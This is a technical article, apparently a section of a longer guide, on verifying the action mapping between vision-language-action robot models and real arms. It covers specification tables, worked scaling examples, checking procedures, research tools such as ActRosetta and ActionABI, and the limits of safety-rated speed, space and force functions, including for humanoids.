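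How errors add up depends on the position each command starts from. If each command starts from the arm's latest position, an error of 0.002 radians per command is too small to notice, but at 20 commands a second it grows to 1.2 radians, or about 69°, in half a minute. Camera feedback might correct some of this, but a reviewer shouldn't assume it will.

A team can keep most of the benefit of relative commands without making the review much harder. The model outputs relative movements, and the deployment software adds them to the joint positions measured when the camera image was taken. The software can then check the resulting absolute targets against the joint limits before sending them. If a message arrives twice, the arm receives the same target again.

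The scaling method affects the review too. In the same experiments, z-score scaling averaged a success rate of 55.0%, compared with 47.5% for min-max scaling and 47.4% for scaling by the 1st and 99th percentiles. But z-score outputs have no fixed limits, and about 10% of the training values were above 1.5 or below -1.5. An integrator who clipped outputs at ±1.5 to limit the arm's movement would also cut off some of the larger movements the model had learned. The specification therefore has to state whether the software clips outputs, and at what limits.

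### A specification for a seven-joint arm

The sample below is for an upright, table-mounted arm with a gripper. The model outputs relative joint commands, and the deployment software converts them into absolute targets. The sample uses percentile scaling, which gives the outputs a fixed range, although a team might get better performance from z-scores. The values are illustrative, and real ones have to come from the robot's manual, the training data and the risk assessment.

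| Field | Value | Unit | Source | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output order | Joints 1 to 7, numbered from the base, then gripper | – | model_card.md | Model developer |
| Output scale | −1 to 1 for joints, 0 to 1 for gripper | None | model_card.md | Model developer |
| 1st percentiles, joints 1 to 7 | −0.30, −0.25, −0.28, −0.35, −0.30, −0.32, −0.40 | rad | action_stats.json | Model developer |
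| 99th percentiles, joints 1 to 7 | 0.34, 0.27, 0.26, 0.31, 0.30, 0.36, 0.42 | rad | action_stats.json | Model developer |
| Outputs beyond the scale | Clip to the nearest end | – | interface.yaml | Integrator |
| Joint control mode | Relative position | – | model_card.md | Model developer |
| Starting point for every action in a chunk | Joint positions measured at the time of the camera image | – | model_card.md | Model developer |
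| Gripper control mode | Absolute opening: 0 is closed, 1 is fully open | Fraction of 0.080 m | model_card.md | Model developer |
| Joint signs, from training data to controller | 1, 1, 1, −1, 1, 1, 1 | None | interface.yaml | Integrator |
| Joint offsets, from training data to controller | 0 for all joints | rad | interface.yaml | Integrator |
| Extra controller scale | 1 | None | controller.xml | Integrator |
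| Unit of controller commands | Degrees; 1 rad = 57.2958° | ° | controller.xml | Robot maker |
| Joint limits, plus or minus, joints 1 to 7 | 2.88, 2.00, 2.88, 2.61, 2.88, 2.09, 2.96 | rad | arm.urdf | Robot maker |
| Largest change between commands | 0.05 for each joint | rad | interface.yaml | Integrator |
| Command rate | 20 | Commands per second | interface.yaml | Integrator |
| Chunk | 10 actions predicted, 5 executed | Actions | interface.yaml | Integrator |
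| Expiry | 500 after the camera image | ms | interface.yaml | Integrator |
| Response to a failed check | Hold position and log the command | – | interface.yaml | Integrator |
| Base frame | ISO 9787, with Z pointing up | – | arm.urdf | Robot maker |
| Tool centre point, from flange | 0, 0, 0.150 | m | safety_config.bin | Integrator |
| Payload | 0.9 | kg | safety_config.bin | Integrator |
| Joint stiffness | 400 for all joints | N·m/rad | controller.xml | Integrator |
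| Joint damping | 40 for all joints | N·m·s/rad | controller.xml | Integrator |
| Safety-rated tool speed limit | 0.25 | m/s | safety_config.bin | Integrator |

A checksum applies to a whole file, so the specification records versions and checksums for each file. The codes here are shortened, and all the values are made up.

| File | Version | Checksum |
|---|---|---|
| checkpoint.safetensors | 3.1 | 7be2…41c9 |
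| model_card.md | 3.1 | c05d…a812 |
| action_stats.json | 3.1 | 19fa…6e30 |
| decoder.py | 1.4 | e471…0b5d |
| interface.yaml | 1.6 | 52c8…f7a4 |
| arm.urdf | 2.0 | 8d13…92be |
| controller.xml | 5.2 | b69e…3c07 |
| safety_config.bin | 8 | 046f…d1e5 |

The specification should also include at least one worked example, so that a tester knows what to expect. Suppose the output for joint 4 is 0.5 in the fifth action of a chunk, and the controller measured that joint at −70° when the camera took the image.

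1. Find the position on the output scale: (0.5 + 1) / 2 = 0.75.
2. Restore the physical size: −0.35 + 0.75 × (0.31 − (−0.35)) = 0.145 rad.
3. Apply the joint's sign: −0.145 rad.
4. Convert to the controller's unit: −0.145 × 57.2958 = −8.31°.
5. Add the measured position: −70° − 8.31° = −78.31°.

If the software skipped the third step, the target would be −61.69°, about 17° from the correct one. Both targets are within the joint's limits, so a limit check wouldn't catch the error.

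The 0.05 rad limit between commands isn't safety-rated either. At 20 commands a second, it allows a joint to turn at 1 rad/s. A fingertip 0.8 m from that joint's axis would then move at 0.8 m/s, more than three times the safety-rated limit of 0.25 m/s. The value in interface.yaml can reduce sudden movements, but the safety function still has to stop the arm.

Any change to a value or a file should create a new version of the whole specification, even if the checkpoint stays the same. Each owner approves changes to their own fields, and the integrator approves the whole document. If nobody can supply a value, the entry should be "unknown" rather than a plausible default. With the files listed in the π0.5 question, both percentile rows would be "unknown", and the integrator would have a clear reason not to connect the model to a real arm.

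## Checking the mapping before deployment and after changes

An interface specification describes how the mapping should work, but the installed system may not follow it. The published parts of the robot safety standards contain no procedure for checking this, so the one below combines aviation's file checks with methods from recent research. It starts with the easiest checks, and the real robot moves only in the last one.

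| Check | What it finds | What it misses | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Compare file identities | Old, edited or swapped files | Mistakes in the approved files | Every checksum and setting on the robot's computer matches the specification |
| 2. Check ranges and units | Missing units, swapped limits, values of the wrong size | Wrong values of ordinary size | Every value has a unit and is in its permitted range, and the statistics equal those used in training |
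| 3. Run the training and deployment code on the same motions | Differences in scale, offset, frame, order and chunk handling | Errors that both programs share, and settings that exist only on the new robot | The results agree to within rounding over at least two chunks |
| 4. Infer conventions from logs | Swapped or reversed axes, and absolute commands labelled as relative | Often the scale, reference frame and gripper direction | Nothing contradicts the specification; a field that the log can't settle stays "unknown" |
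| 5. Replay recorded motions in simulation | Errors that change the arm's path | Differences between the simulated and real arms | The simulated path matches the recorded one within a set tolerance |
| 6. Move each axis slowly on the real robot | A wrong axis, direction or distance | Small errors, and errors that appear only in fast or long motions | The right axis moves the right way by the right amount, and the others stay still |

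If a check fails, the team fixes the fault and starts again from check 1, because the fix has probably changed a file.

### Files, ranges and units

The team has to compare all eight files listed in the sample specification, not just the checkpoint. It also has to read settings such as unnorm_key from the running program, because the program can load the right config.json and still use the wrong block of statistics from it.

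A range check catches only some unit errors. Joint 4 of the sample arm can turn 2.61 rad, or about 150°, in either direction. If the software sends −78, meaning degrees, to a controller that takes radians, the target is far outside that limit and the check catches the error. If it sends −1.37, meaning radians, to a controller that takes degrees, the target is well inside the limit and the check misses the error, so the team has to confirm the unit separately.

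For normalization statistics, the pass mark on Tai's displacement measure should be zero, because many replays failed even when the displacement was small.

### Earlier tools for finding unit and frame errors

Software can also check program code for unit errors. *Lightweight Detection of Physical Unit Inconsistencies without Program Annotations* (Ore, Detweiler and Elbaum, 2017) notes that as early as 1978, Karr and Loveman called for programming languages that handle units. The paper presents Phriky-Units, a tool that works on existing C++ code for ROS. It starts from 246 quantities with known units in ROS's shared libraries, such as a robot's forward speed in metres per second, and follows them through a program's calculations. In code for the Romeo robot, it found a distance calculation that added metres to metres squared. The developers fixed the error as soon as the researchers asked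 about it.

*PhysFrame* (Kate, Chinn and colleagues, 2021) does something similar for reference frames. It uses ROS conventions to work out the frame of each variable and reports code that combines frames incorrectly. The researchers in both studies read the code behind every report to decide whether the error was real.

| Tool and type of report | Code tested | Real errors | False alarms | Share that were real |
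|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phriky-Units, high confidence | 213 ROS systems | 40 | 6 | 87% |
| Phriky-Units, low confidence | The same systems | 64 | 107 | 37% |
| PhysFrame, all reports | 180 ROS projects | 154 | 36 | 81% |
| PhysFrame, incorrect conversions between frames | The same projects | 8 | 9 | 47% |

The last row is the closest to a wrong action mapping, and more than half of its reports were false alarms. PhysFrame's overall figure is higher mainly because 108 of its 190 reports concerned missing frame labels, which are easier to identify. Neither study measured how many errors its tool missed.

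Phriky-Units checks the kind of quantity but not the size of the unit, so it can't distinguish centimetres from metres. Its 2018 successor, which Kate, Ore and colleagues describe in *Phys*, has the same weakness. But it also uses hints such as variable names, and it reported about twice as many inconsistencies as Phriky-Units, of which 85% were real.

*SA4U* (Taylor, Wang and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool that checks drone software for errors in units and reference frames, and treats centimetres and metres as different units. It found 14 previously unknown errors in ArduPilot and PX4, two widely used drone programs. The paper also describes an older ArduPilot bug in which the code subtracted metres from centimetres, so it could fail to detect that a drone would pass too close to an obstacle.

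These tools are of limited use for a VLA model because they read C or C++ source code, and much of a VLA's mapping is in Python programs and data files. An integrator can still run them on the ROS software around the model, but a clean report wouldn't show that the statistics belong to the robot.

### Three mismatches in a navigation model

Running recorded motions through the training code and then the deployment code can reveal a mismatch, even if nobody knows which conventions either program uses. For an arm, the training code scales a recorded motion to the model's range, and the deployment code converts the result back into a motion, which should be the same as the original if the two programs match.

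*Was the Model Given the Right Action?* (Apon, Hasan and Rahman, 2026) applies this idea to Navigation World Models (NWM), a published model that predicts what a moving robot's camera will see. NWM takes actions as input, so its software converts physical movements into the model's numbers, the reverse of what a VLA needs. A wrong conversion makes the predicted images wrong instead of sending the robot the wrong way.

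The code for evaluating NWM prepared actions differently from the code for training it. In the table, a chunk is the movement covered by one prediction.

| Field | Training code | Evaluation code |
|---|---|---|
| Reference frame | Uses the robot's heading at the start of each chunk | Keeps the heading from the start of the first chunk |
| Offset | Subtracts one third from the scaled forward movement in every chunk | Subtracts it only in the first chunk |
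| Turning angle | Keeps each chunk's turn between −180° and 180° | Jumps by about 360° when the total turn passes 180° |

Suppose the robot turns 90° to the left in the first chunk and drives one unit forward in the second. The training code multiplies forward movement by 0.267 and subtracts one third, so the model should receive about −0.07 for forward movement and 0 for sideways movement. The evaluation code still uses the original heading, so it treats the drive as sideways movement and gives the model 0 for forward movement and 0.25 for sideways movement.

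The two programs agree on the first chunk, so a test of only the first step would pass. A useful test needs at least two chunks, with a turn before the last movement.

Apon and colleagues then gave the model correctly prepared actions, without retraining it. On 150 recorded clips, the average image-prediction error fell 42%, from 0.240 to 0.139, as measured by DreamSim, which scores how different two images look. The predictions also followed the robot's movements better. For each of 50 clips, the researchers generated one prediction from the clip's own actions and four from the actions of other recordings. By chance, the prediction from the clip's own actions would be the closest to the real final image in 10 clips. It was the closest in 15 clips before the correction and 40 after it.

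Correcting only one mismatch could make the predictions worse. In a smaller test on 50 clips, the errors were:

| Correction | Prediction error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.236 |
| Offset only | 0.284 |
| Reference frame only | 0.149 |
| All | 0.135 |

The missing offset had apparently cancelled out some of the error from the wrong reference frame, so restoring the offset exposed the full effect of the wrong frame. A team that fixed the offset first and saw the score get worse might well have undone the correction.

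The mismatches also affected comparisons between models. Two competing models, EgoWM and RAE-NWM, had lower errors than NWM before the correction. Afterwards, NWM was slightly ahead of EgoWM and level with RAE-NWM. The evaluation code for at least one later model, MWM, has all three mismatches.

### How well ActRosetta works

Apon and colleagues built a tool, ActRosetta, so that others can run the same comparison. It sends short test paths through the training and evaluation code, and different motions reveal different errors:

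- Standing still reveals an offset.
- Moving along each axis reveals swapped or reversed axes.
- Turning and then moving reveals a wrong reference frame.
- Turning past 180° reveals a difference in how the programs handle angles.

ActRosetta first reports whether the outputs differ. It then names a field as responsible only if it finds a path on which that field alone changes the result. If it has enough information, it also converts the evaluation inputs into the ones the model expects.

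The final test used 240 pairs of programs with known differences. ActRosetta detected all 91 pairs that differed and raised no false alarm on the 53 that behaved identically. The other pairs tested harder cases, such as noisy data. ActRosetta named exactly the right fields in 73 of the 91 pairs, or 80%, short of the researchers' 95% target. In the other 18, it declined to answer nine times, named too few fields or none eight times, and named a wrong field once. In 38 of the 91 pairs, the evaluation output held enough information to reconstruct the correct input, and ActRosetta repaired all 38.

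Detecting the differences was easier than finding their causes. Random test paths detected 90 of the 91 differences, 84 of them after only five movements. A small team can therefore get most of the benefit by running varied motions through both programs and comparing the numbers, though it would have to work out the cause of any difference itself. In their own simple comparison, Apon and colleagues counted any relative difference above one part in a million. That threshold is also reasonable for an arm if both programs use sufficiently precise numbers.

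The researchers also audited 40 public repositories that they had not examined before. Of these, 28 calculate actions from recorded positions, and the simple comparison ran on 26. It found five mismatches, and the researchers found no others when they read the code, though their reading was not exhaustive. ActRosetta did not identify the cause of any of the five, because their conventions fell outside the set it covers. Only one mismatch, in the LCVN repository, may affect a model's evaluation. The actions there arrive one step early, but nobody has measured the effect because no trained model is public.

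The results on known differences are probably optimistic, because AI agents wrote the test programs from a description of the conventions ActRosetta covers. Those conventions describe movement on a flat surface, so the tool can't name errors in a seven-joint arm. Most of the evidence on prediction error comes from one model and one dataset. On two other datasets, the correction lowered NWM's error by only 0.005 and 0.006, because its predictions there hardly responded to actions.

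The correction has also not been shown to improve robot control. In a simulated building, it didn't measurably improve how well NWM followed commands or chose routes to a goal. NWM's own planning code prepares actions separately and correctly, so the mismatches didn't affect its published planning results.

A good score doesn't prove that the mapping is right either. When Apon and colleagues doubled the distances they gave to DrivingWorld, a model that predicts driving scenes, its prediction error fell. They couldn't tell whether the supplied distances were wrong or the model tends to predict too little movement, so a team should compare the numbers directly before it looks at performance.

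### Inferring conventions from logs

Sometimes the training code is missing, and a team has only a log of commands and the movements that followed. *ActionABI* (Attri, 2026) presents a tool for this case. It tries combinations of axis order, sign, scale, delay and command type, and checks how well each explains the movements in recordings that were set aside. If several combinations fit about equally well, the tool keeps them all and does not produce a converter.

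It is often impossible to determine the action mapping from a log alone. If an arm barely moves, absolute and relative commands can fit the data equally well. Attri built 100 artificial test cases, 25 of them ambiguous. A method that always picks the best fit gave an unjustified answer in all 25 ambiguous cases, while ActionABI abstained in those cases and answered the other 75 correctly.

Simulated robot movements were harder. In 90 logs from a simulated arm, the best-fitting convention was right this often:

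| Field | Correct |
|---|---|
| Sign of each axis | 84% |
| Order of the axes | 80% |
| Absolute, relative or velocity command | 74% |
| Delay | 66% |
| Scale | 31% |

Even 84% accuracy per axis is too low for choosing signs, because all six would be right only about a third of the time if errors on different axes were independent. The scale was usually too small because the simulated arm moved less than commanded, as Chen also found in LIBERO. It is hard to tell a wrong scale from a weak controller using only a log of movements.

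ActionABI avoided false certainty on these logs by abstaining, but its list of remaining possibilities included the true convention for only 39% of them. An integrator should treat an abstention as "unknown" and not assume that one of the listed options is right.

Attri also ran ActionABI on 35 public robot datasets and compared its answers with 139 documented conventions. The tool gave a unique answer for five, all of which matched the documentation, and abstained on 115. Most of the others were partial matches, and none contradicted the documentation. This is safe, but the integrator still has to determine most of the conventions.

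The documentation for these datasets contained at least five incompatible gripper conventions, and a value of 1 meant "open" in some and "closed" in others. ActionABI couldn't determine which meaning applied in any real dataset, because the arm's position doesn't show whether the gripper is open.

Planned test movements can provide evidence that an ordinary log lacks. In *ActionShift* (2026), a companion benchmark by Attri, a method that learned only from passive observation failed completely. Adding test movements raised success from almost zero to 72% in one setting and 79% in another, both with only absolute commands. Attri's evidence comes from simulation and existing datasets, so nobody has yet shown how well either approach works on a real arm.

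### Replaying recordings in simulation

A replay tests the deployment code and controller settings together. The team takes recorded motions, scales them as the training code does, and sends them through the installed mapping to a simulated arm. The recordings should include turns, gripper movements and several action chunks.

Task completion is a poor test of whether the mapping is correct. In Tai's experiments, some replays succeeded with partly wrong statistics, while 15 of 120 recordings failed even when replayed with the correct statistics.

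Comparing paths is more informative. The team replays the original commands without scaling, then replays them through the installed mapping, and measures the distance between the two paths. A tolerance of 1 mm would be strict enough for most tasks, and the team can relax it if repeated replays of the same commands differ by more than that.

The simulated arm must also match the real arm's joint directions, zero positions and command rate. If someone copied these from the training robot, a mapping that suits that robot could pass the replay but fail on the new one.

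### Moving the real arm

In the last check, the mapping moves real hardware for the first time, so everyone stays outside the arm's reach and one person holds the emergency stop. Before this check, the team tests the speed limit and the emergency stop. The team then moves one axis at a time, in both directions, and moves the gripper last.

For a model that outputs tool movements, the team should repeat the test with the wrist turned by 90°, because a wrong reference frame has no visible effect while the tool's axes line up with the base's. Attri found conflicting evidence about the frame in the datasets' logs and similarly recommends test movements on the robot.

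### An acceptance test with a planted error

A team can test its checking procedure by planting an error and seeing which checks detect it. A reversed sign is a good choice because its effect can be large. When Apon and colleagues planted 14 different errors in NWM's inputs, a reversed sign raised the prediction error most, by 0.513, while a one-step delay raised it by 0.006.

The example below uses the elbow (joint 4) of the arm in the sample specification. The joint's angle increases as the elbow bends in the training data but decreases on the new arm, so the correct sign is −1. A colleague who won't run the test changes the sign to 1 in interface.yaml, then updates the value and checksum in the specification. This simulates an honest mistake by the person who wrote the specification.

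The test movement is 0.04 rad, spread evenly over the five actions that the robot executes from one prediction. The last action works like this:

1. The test program sends an output of 0.182 for joint 4. Its position on the output scale is (0.182 + 1) / 2 = 0.591.
2. The decoder restores the physical size: −0.35 + 0.591 × 0.66 = 0.040 rad.
3. With the correct sign, this becomes −0.040 rad, or −2.29°.
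4. If the elbow started at −70°, its target is −72.29°. With the planted error, the target is −67.71°.

If the fingertip is 0.55 m from the elbow's axis, it moves about 22 mm in a quarter of a second. Its average speed of 88 mm per second is about a third of the arm's safety-rated limit.

Each of the other joints needs its own output to stay still, such as −0.063 for joint 1, because an output of 0 would move most of them.

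The team tests joint 4 with four outputs:

| Output | Correct movement | Movement with the planted error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.061 | None | None |
| 0.182 | Bends by 2.29° | Straightens by 2.29° |
| −0.061 | Straightens by 2.29° | Bends by 2.29° |
| 0 | Straightens by 1.15° | Bends by 1.15° |

The test passes only if the elbow moves in the right direction, its angle is within 0.25° of the expected value, and no other joint moves by more than 0.1°. These tolerances are illustrative, and a real team would base them on how precisely its arm holds a position.

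Most of the procedure misses the planted error:

| Check | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| File identities | Pass | The colleague updated the specification and its checksum |
| Ranges and units | Pass | Both targets are well within the joint's limits |
| Training and deployment code | Pass | The training code has no setting for the new arm's joint directions |
| Logs | Pass | The arm follows its commands, so the log looks consistent |
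| Simulation | Fail | The elbow straightens when it should bend, provided that the simulated joint turns the same way as the real one |
| Real arm | Fail | The tester sees the elbow straighten |

The last check works only if the expected direction comes from outside the specification. If the tester calculated it from the altered file, the expected change would be +2.29°, the controller would show about the same, and the arm would pass. The test sheet should therefore describe the movement in words, such as "the elbow bends and the gripper moves towards the base", based on a video of the training robot.

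Testing on the real arm can't replace the easier checks, though. A tolerance of 0.25° is about 11% of the test movement, so a 5% scale error would pass. Comparing the statistics with those from training would catch that error immediately. Once the team has found the planted sign error, it restores the original files and runs the whole procedure on all seven joints and the gripper.

### When to repeat the checks

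The team should repeat the checks after any change that could alter the mapping, even if EU law wouldn't count it as a substantial modification. Check 1 applies every time, and the table lists the other checks that matter most.

| Change | What it can alter | Checks to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New weights | The statistics, output order or control mode that the model expects | All, though check 4 only if documentation is missing |
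| New normalization statistics | The size of every movement, and the output that means "stand still" | 2, 3, 5 and 6 |
| New gripper | Opening range and direction, tool centre point and payload | 2 and 6, plus the safety settings |
| New controller firmware | Units, joint directions, zero positions and default settings | 2, 5 and 6 |
| New calibration of the joints or camera | Zero positions, or the conversion from the camera's frame to the robot's | 2, 5 and 6 |
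| New control rate or number of actions per prediction | Speed, and how one chunk joins the next | 3, 5 and 6 |
| New software for running the model | The model's outputs, even with the same weights | 3, 5 and 6 |

Teams probably overlook new statistics most often. *FAN* observes that developers generally treat statistics as a fixed property of a dataset, so replacing them may not feel like changing the robot.

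A change in the software that runs the model is also easy to overlook. Many VLA models start from random numbers and refine them into actions over several steps. *vla.cpp* (2026), which describes a program for running several of these models, notes that π0 counts its steps from 1 down to 0, while GR00T-N1.7 counts from 0 up to 1. Replacement software that counts in the wrong direction could produce wrong actions even with the correct weights. To test for this, the team gives the old and new software the same images, instruction and random numbers, and compares the actions.

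If several things have to change, the team should test after each change where possible. The errors in NWM partly cancelled each other out, and two new errors on a robot could do the same until someone fixes one.

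## What safety-rated limits catch and miss

A team can run all of these checks as ordinary quality control, without a safety assessor. If the mapping is safety-related, the team also has to set a required reliability for it and document it as carefully as a speed limit. The main argument against treating the mapping as safety-related is that separate safety functions limit the robot whatever the model commands, while the main argument for it is that a robot can injure someone without exceeding any of its limits.

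### The case for relying on limits

Nobody can yet verify a learned model to the reliability that safety functions need. *Safety Related Functions and Interfaces*, from the manual of Universal Robots, a large maker of robot arms, lists each of the arm's safety functions at performance level d, which means less than one dangerous failure in a million hours. To show by testing alone, with 95% confidence, that a learned model meets this level, a team would need to run it for about three million hours without a dangerous failure, and start again with each new checkpoint. Agility Robotics, a US maker of humanoid robots, had logged a little over 65,000 hours with all its customers by September 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026).

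For ordinary safety circuits, engineers avoid such long tests by calculating reliability from the failure rates of the parts. No accepted calculation of this kind exists for a large neural network. In *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe the same mismatch between AI perception, which is probabilistic, and industrial standards, which require deterministic behaviour.

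The usual answer is to keep protection separate from the model. Sharif (2026), in *Rethinking robotic safety*, calls for a "deterministic safety kernel" that behaves predictably even when the AI fails. Sharif's company, 3Laws, sells robot safety software, but manufacturers without that commercial interest use similar designs. In *Built for the Real World*, Agility Robotics describes adding a safety PLC to its humanoid, Digit, to step in if the main control system has a bug or makes a bad decision.

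With this design, the safety functions already have to handle bad commands from the model, and a wrong action mapping is one more source of them. Verifying the mapping wouldn't make the safety functions unnecessary, because a correct mapping would still pass the model's dangerous actions on to the robot. This is the best argument for treating mapping errors as a performance problem.

### How the four limits work

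**Speed monitoring** stops the robot if a chosen point moves too fast. Universal Robots limits the speed of the elbow, the flange and the centre of each tool position that the user has entered. These speeds are measured relative to the robot's base, so if the arm rides on a rail at 300 mm/s, a tool moving at 250 mm/s relative to the base can approach a person at 550 mm/s. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* reports that manufacturers will have to explain how to apply the speed limit when the whole base moves, and describes this as puzzling.

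**Space limits** keep the joints or the tool inside a permitted region. On Universal Robots' arms, an integrator can also limit the tool's orientation. The arm slows before it reaches a boundary so that it can stop in time. A boundary can apply to the tool alone or to both the tool and the elbow, so the integrator has to include the elbow if it could hit someone.

**Speed and separation monitoring** uses sensors to track people, and slows or stops the robot before they can reach it. In simplified form, the minimum distance is:

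distance = person's speed × (reaction time + stopping time) + robot's speed × reaction time + robot's stopping distance + allowances for measurement error

Suppose a person walks at 1.6 m/s towards an arm moving at 0.25 m/s, and the system takes 0.1 s to react and 0.3 s to stop the arm. The person covers 0.64 m in that time, while the arm moves 0.025 m before it starts braking and 0.04 m as it stops. The required separation is therefore about 0.7 m before allowances. Most of that is the person's walking, so a reversed sign in the mapping makes little difference to it at this arm speed.

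**Power and force limiting** allows contact but limits how hard it can be. IBF Solutions distinguishes quasi-static contact, in which the robot clamps part of the body, from transient contact, in which the person can move away. According to *Physical AI*, the permitted speed for transient contact depends on the moving mass, the contact area and the stiffness of the body part. The requirements are somewhat lighter for small robots, with thresholds that a functional safety engineer writing in ELE Times lists as less than 10 kg, 250 mm/s and 50 N.

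The table shows which limit is most likely to respond to each kind of mapping error once a person is close to the arm.

| Mapping error | Limit most likely to act | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Steps too long | Speed monitoring | A slow task stays under the limit at several times its intended speed |
| Reversed direction | Space limits, at the boundary | The arm moves towards a person inside the permitted space |
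| Constant drift | Space limits, at the boundary | The tool leaves its path at low speed |
| Wrong tool rotation | Tool orientation limit, if the integrator has set one | A pan tips, or a blade turns towards someone |
| Gripper opens when it should close | None, unless the gripper has its own safety function | The robot drops its load |

The last row is a clear gap. Universal Robots warns that its safety system does not protect or monitor the end effector.

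### Errors that stay within every limit

At 20 commands per second, a speed limit of 250 mm/s allows 12.5 mm per command. The drift of 5.5 mm per command calculated from Tai's replays is less than half of that. Whether speed monitoring catches it depends on its direction:

- If the drift is in the intended direction, it goes unnoticed as long as the intended movement is no more than 7 mm per command, or 140 mm/s.
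- If the drift is at right angles to the intended movement, it goes unnoticed up to about 11.2 mm per command (√(12.5² − 5.5²)), or 224 mm/s.
- If the drift opposes the intended movement, it never makes an arm that was within the limit exceed it.

An arm that followed these commands fully would be 110 mm off its path after one second. The speed limit would catch this drift in an arm that should be standing still only if it were set below 110 mm/s, which would make many tasks impractically slow.

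Speed and force limits are also set with little regard for what the gripper holds. If an arm presses on someone with 50 N through a flat pad of 5 cm², the pressure is 10 N/cm². Through a knife edge touching 2 mm² of skin, the same force produces 2,500 N/cm², so a force limit suitable for the pad doesn't protect against the knife. A hot pan can also burn someone with almost no force.

The standards committee recognises this problem. The introduction to ISO 10218-2 (ISO, 2025) contrasts a small but harmful load, such as a hot metal bolt, with a large harmless one, such as a box of paper tissues. The standard also lists programs among the factors that affect risk, and it no longer uses the term "collaborative robot", because only an application can be validated as collaborative. An arm that is safe when it handles tissues may therefore be unsafe when it handles hot bolts, even if it has a complete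 set of certified limits.

The limits may not be independent of the mapping either, because some depend on the same tool and load settings. Universal Robots' *UR10/CB3 User manual* tells users to enter the correct mounting angle, tool mass, TCP offset and safety configuration. An integrator who copies a complete set-up from another cell could get both the mapping and the limits wrong at once. Anyone who relies on the limits to catch mapping errors is assuming that the two won't fail together.

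### When stopping is dangerous

All four limits depend on the robot being able to stop safely. When one of Universal Robots' arms exceeds a safety limit, it makes a category 0 stop, which removes power immediately. The brakes then hold the arm still, but a walking robot that loses power falls over.

Safety standards traditionally treat a machine without power as safe, but a two-legged robot needs power and a working balance controller to stand still. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) call this the "fail-passive gap" in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*. The researchers, who work at Siemens, built a cell of about 3 m by 1.5 m around a Unitree G1 humanoid that picks up small cubes. A conveyor closes off most of the cell, and a light curtain, a row of light beams that detects anything crossing it, guards the open side. If someone breaks a beam or presses the emergency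 stop, a safety PLC sends a wireless command, and the robot has to stop and stay balanced.

Established methods cover the stop function until the command leaves the PLC. In a Siemens reference design that Ding and colleagues use for comparison, detecting the event and deciding to stop together have about six dangerous failures per billion hours. Two switches, whose reliability is also known, then cut the reference machine's power. The humanoid can't use those switches, and nobody has a failure rate for its balancing software, which runs on a computer without a safety rating. The complete stop function therefore has no performance level, however good the light curtain is.

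Agility had a related problem with an earlier Digit, which would fall if it lost communication with its external safety controller. The company then added the onboard PLC and a category 1 stop, which brings the robot to a controlled halt before cutting power. According to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*, the actuators keep their power until the robot can stop without falling.

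A fall can also release far more energy than a speed-limited contact. Humanoid.guide's *Humanoid safety risks draw scrutiny as robots get heavier*, a summary of a Wall Street Journal report from July 2026, gives the weight of the larger humanoids as nearly 200 pounds, or about 90 kg. If the centre of mass of such a robot drops 0.8 m, the fall releases about 700 joules. An arm with 10 kg of moving mass has about 0.3 joules of kinetic energy at 0.25 m/s. The manufacturers interviewed did not know of any serious injury from a humanoid, but few humanoids have worked close to people.

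The balance controller has its own joint signs, zero positions and scales. For the joints used to balance, this mapping is part of the safety function, because the robot needs it to be right to carry out a stop. If an update reverses an ankle joint, the robot may fall even when the safety PLC sends the correct stop command.

Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* recommends that humanoids slow down, reroute or pause instead of always making an emergency stop. This is sensible for a machine that can fall, but rerouting, unlike cutting an arm's power, depends on a correct action mapping. A robot that reroutes with a reversed axis could walk into the person it is meant to avoid.

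### What the industry says

Public statements from 2025 and 2026 mostly concern the limits and rarely mention action mappings. According to Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit*, Roberta Nelson Shea, who leads the ISO working group behind ISO 10218 and also works for Universal Robots, said the 2025 revision brings "much-needed clarity and structure". That is fair for conventional arms, whose limits now have clearer requirements, but it doesn't settle whether an integrator can leave the mapping out of a safety assessment.

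Humanoid makers have been more critical of their own field. Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion* (2025) quotes Melonee Wise, then Agility's chief product officer, as saying of the industry at the 2025 Automate trade show, "We are silent with regards to safety". Agility is helping to write ISO 25785-1, the unfinished standard for balancing robots.

Agility unveiled Digit 5 in September 2026. Earlier models worked behind barriers, but the company designed this one to work near people without barriers. It detects people with AI and new sensors, and can stop or sit down to avoid a collision. Koetsier (2026) reports in *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* that it is due to ship in 2027. Agility has also added FORT Robotics' independent safety system, which includes a pendant that a supervisor can use to stop the robot.

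Digit 5 complicates the case for relying on limits, because one of its protections depends on AI that recognises people. A learned detector should be easier to test than a VLA model because its job is narrower, but if nobody can verify a learned model to the required reliability, that objection applies to the detector too. Agility's response is to measure the AI's safety performance and failures, and to keep monitoring it in use. The company is contributing to ISO/IEC TS 22440 with these aims.

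Companies and researchers also disagree about how far the stopping problem has been solved. An Agility executive says in McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker* that cooperative safety, meaning safe behaviour close to people, is hard, "but we have solved it". Ding and colleagues find no certified way for a balancing humanoid to carry out a stop. Both could be right, because Ding and colleagues tested the G1, which lacks the onboard safety PLC that Agility's Digit has. An assessor would still need to see Agility's evidence for the whole stop, including the balance controller.

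Some roboticists still doubt that walking robots are safe to stand near. Rodney Brooks, a founder of the robot vacuum company iRobot, stays at least 10 feet (about 3 m) away from them, according to *Why iRobot’s founder won’t go within 10 feet of today’s walking robots*. Research on everyday use also has gaps. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most concerned physical safety and fewer covered standards and cybersecurity.

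### A test for the risk assessment

An ordinary risk assessment considers how badly someone could be hurt, how often people are exposed, how likely the dangerous event is and whether people could avoid it. The practical test for the action mapping is therefore whether the risk would be acceptable if the robot made the worst movement its limits allow.

An error in the action mapping affects only performance if the risk assessment would still hold for any motion the safety-rated limits allow. Otherwise, the assessment depends on the robot following its intended path, and the mapping is safety-related because it helps determine that path.

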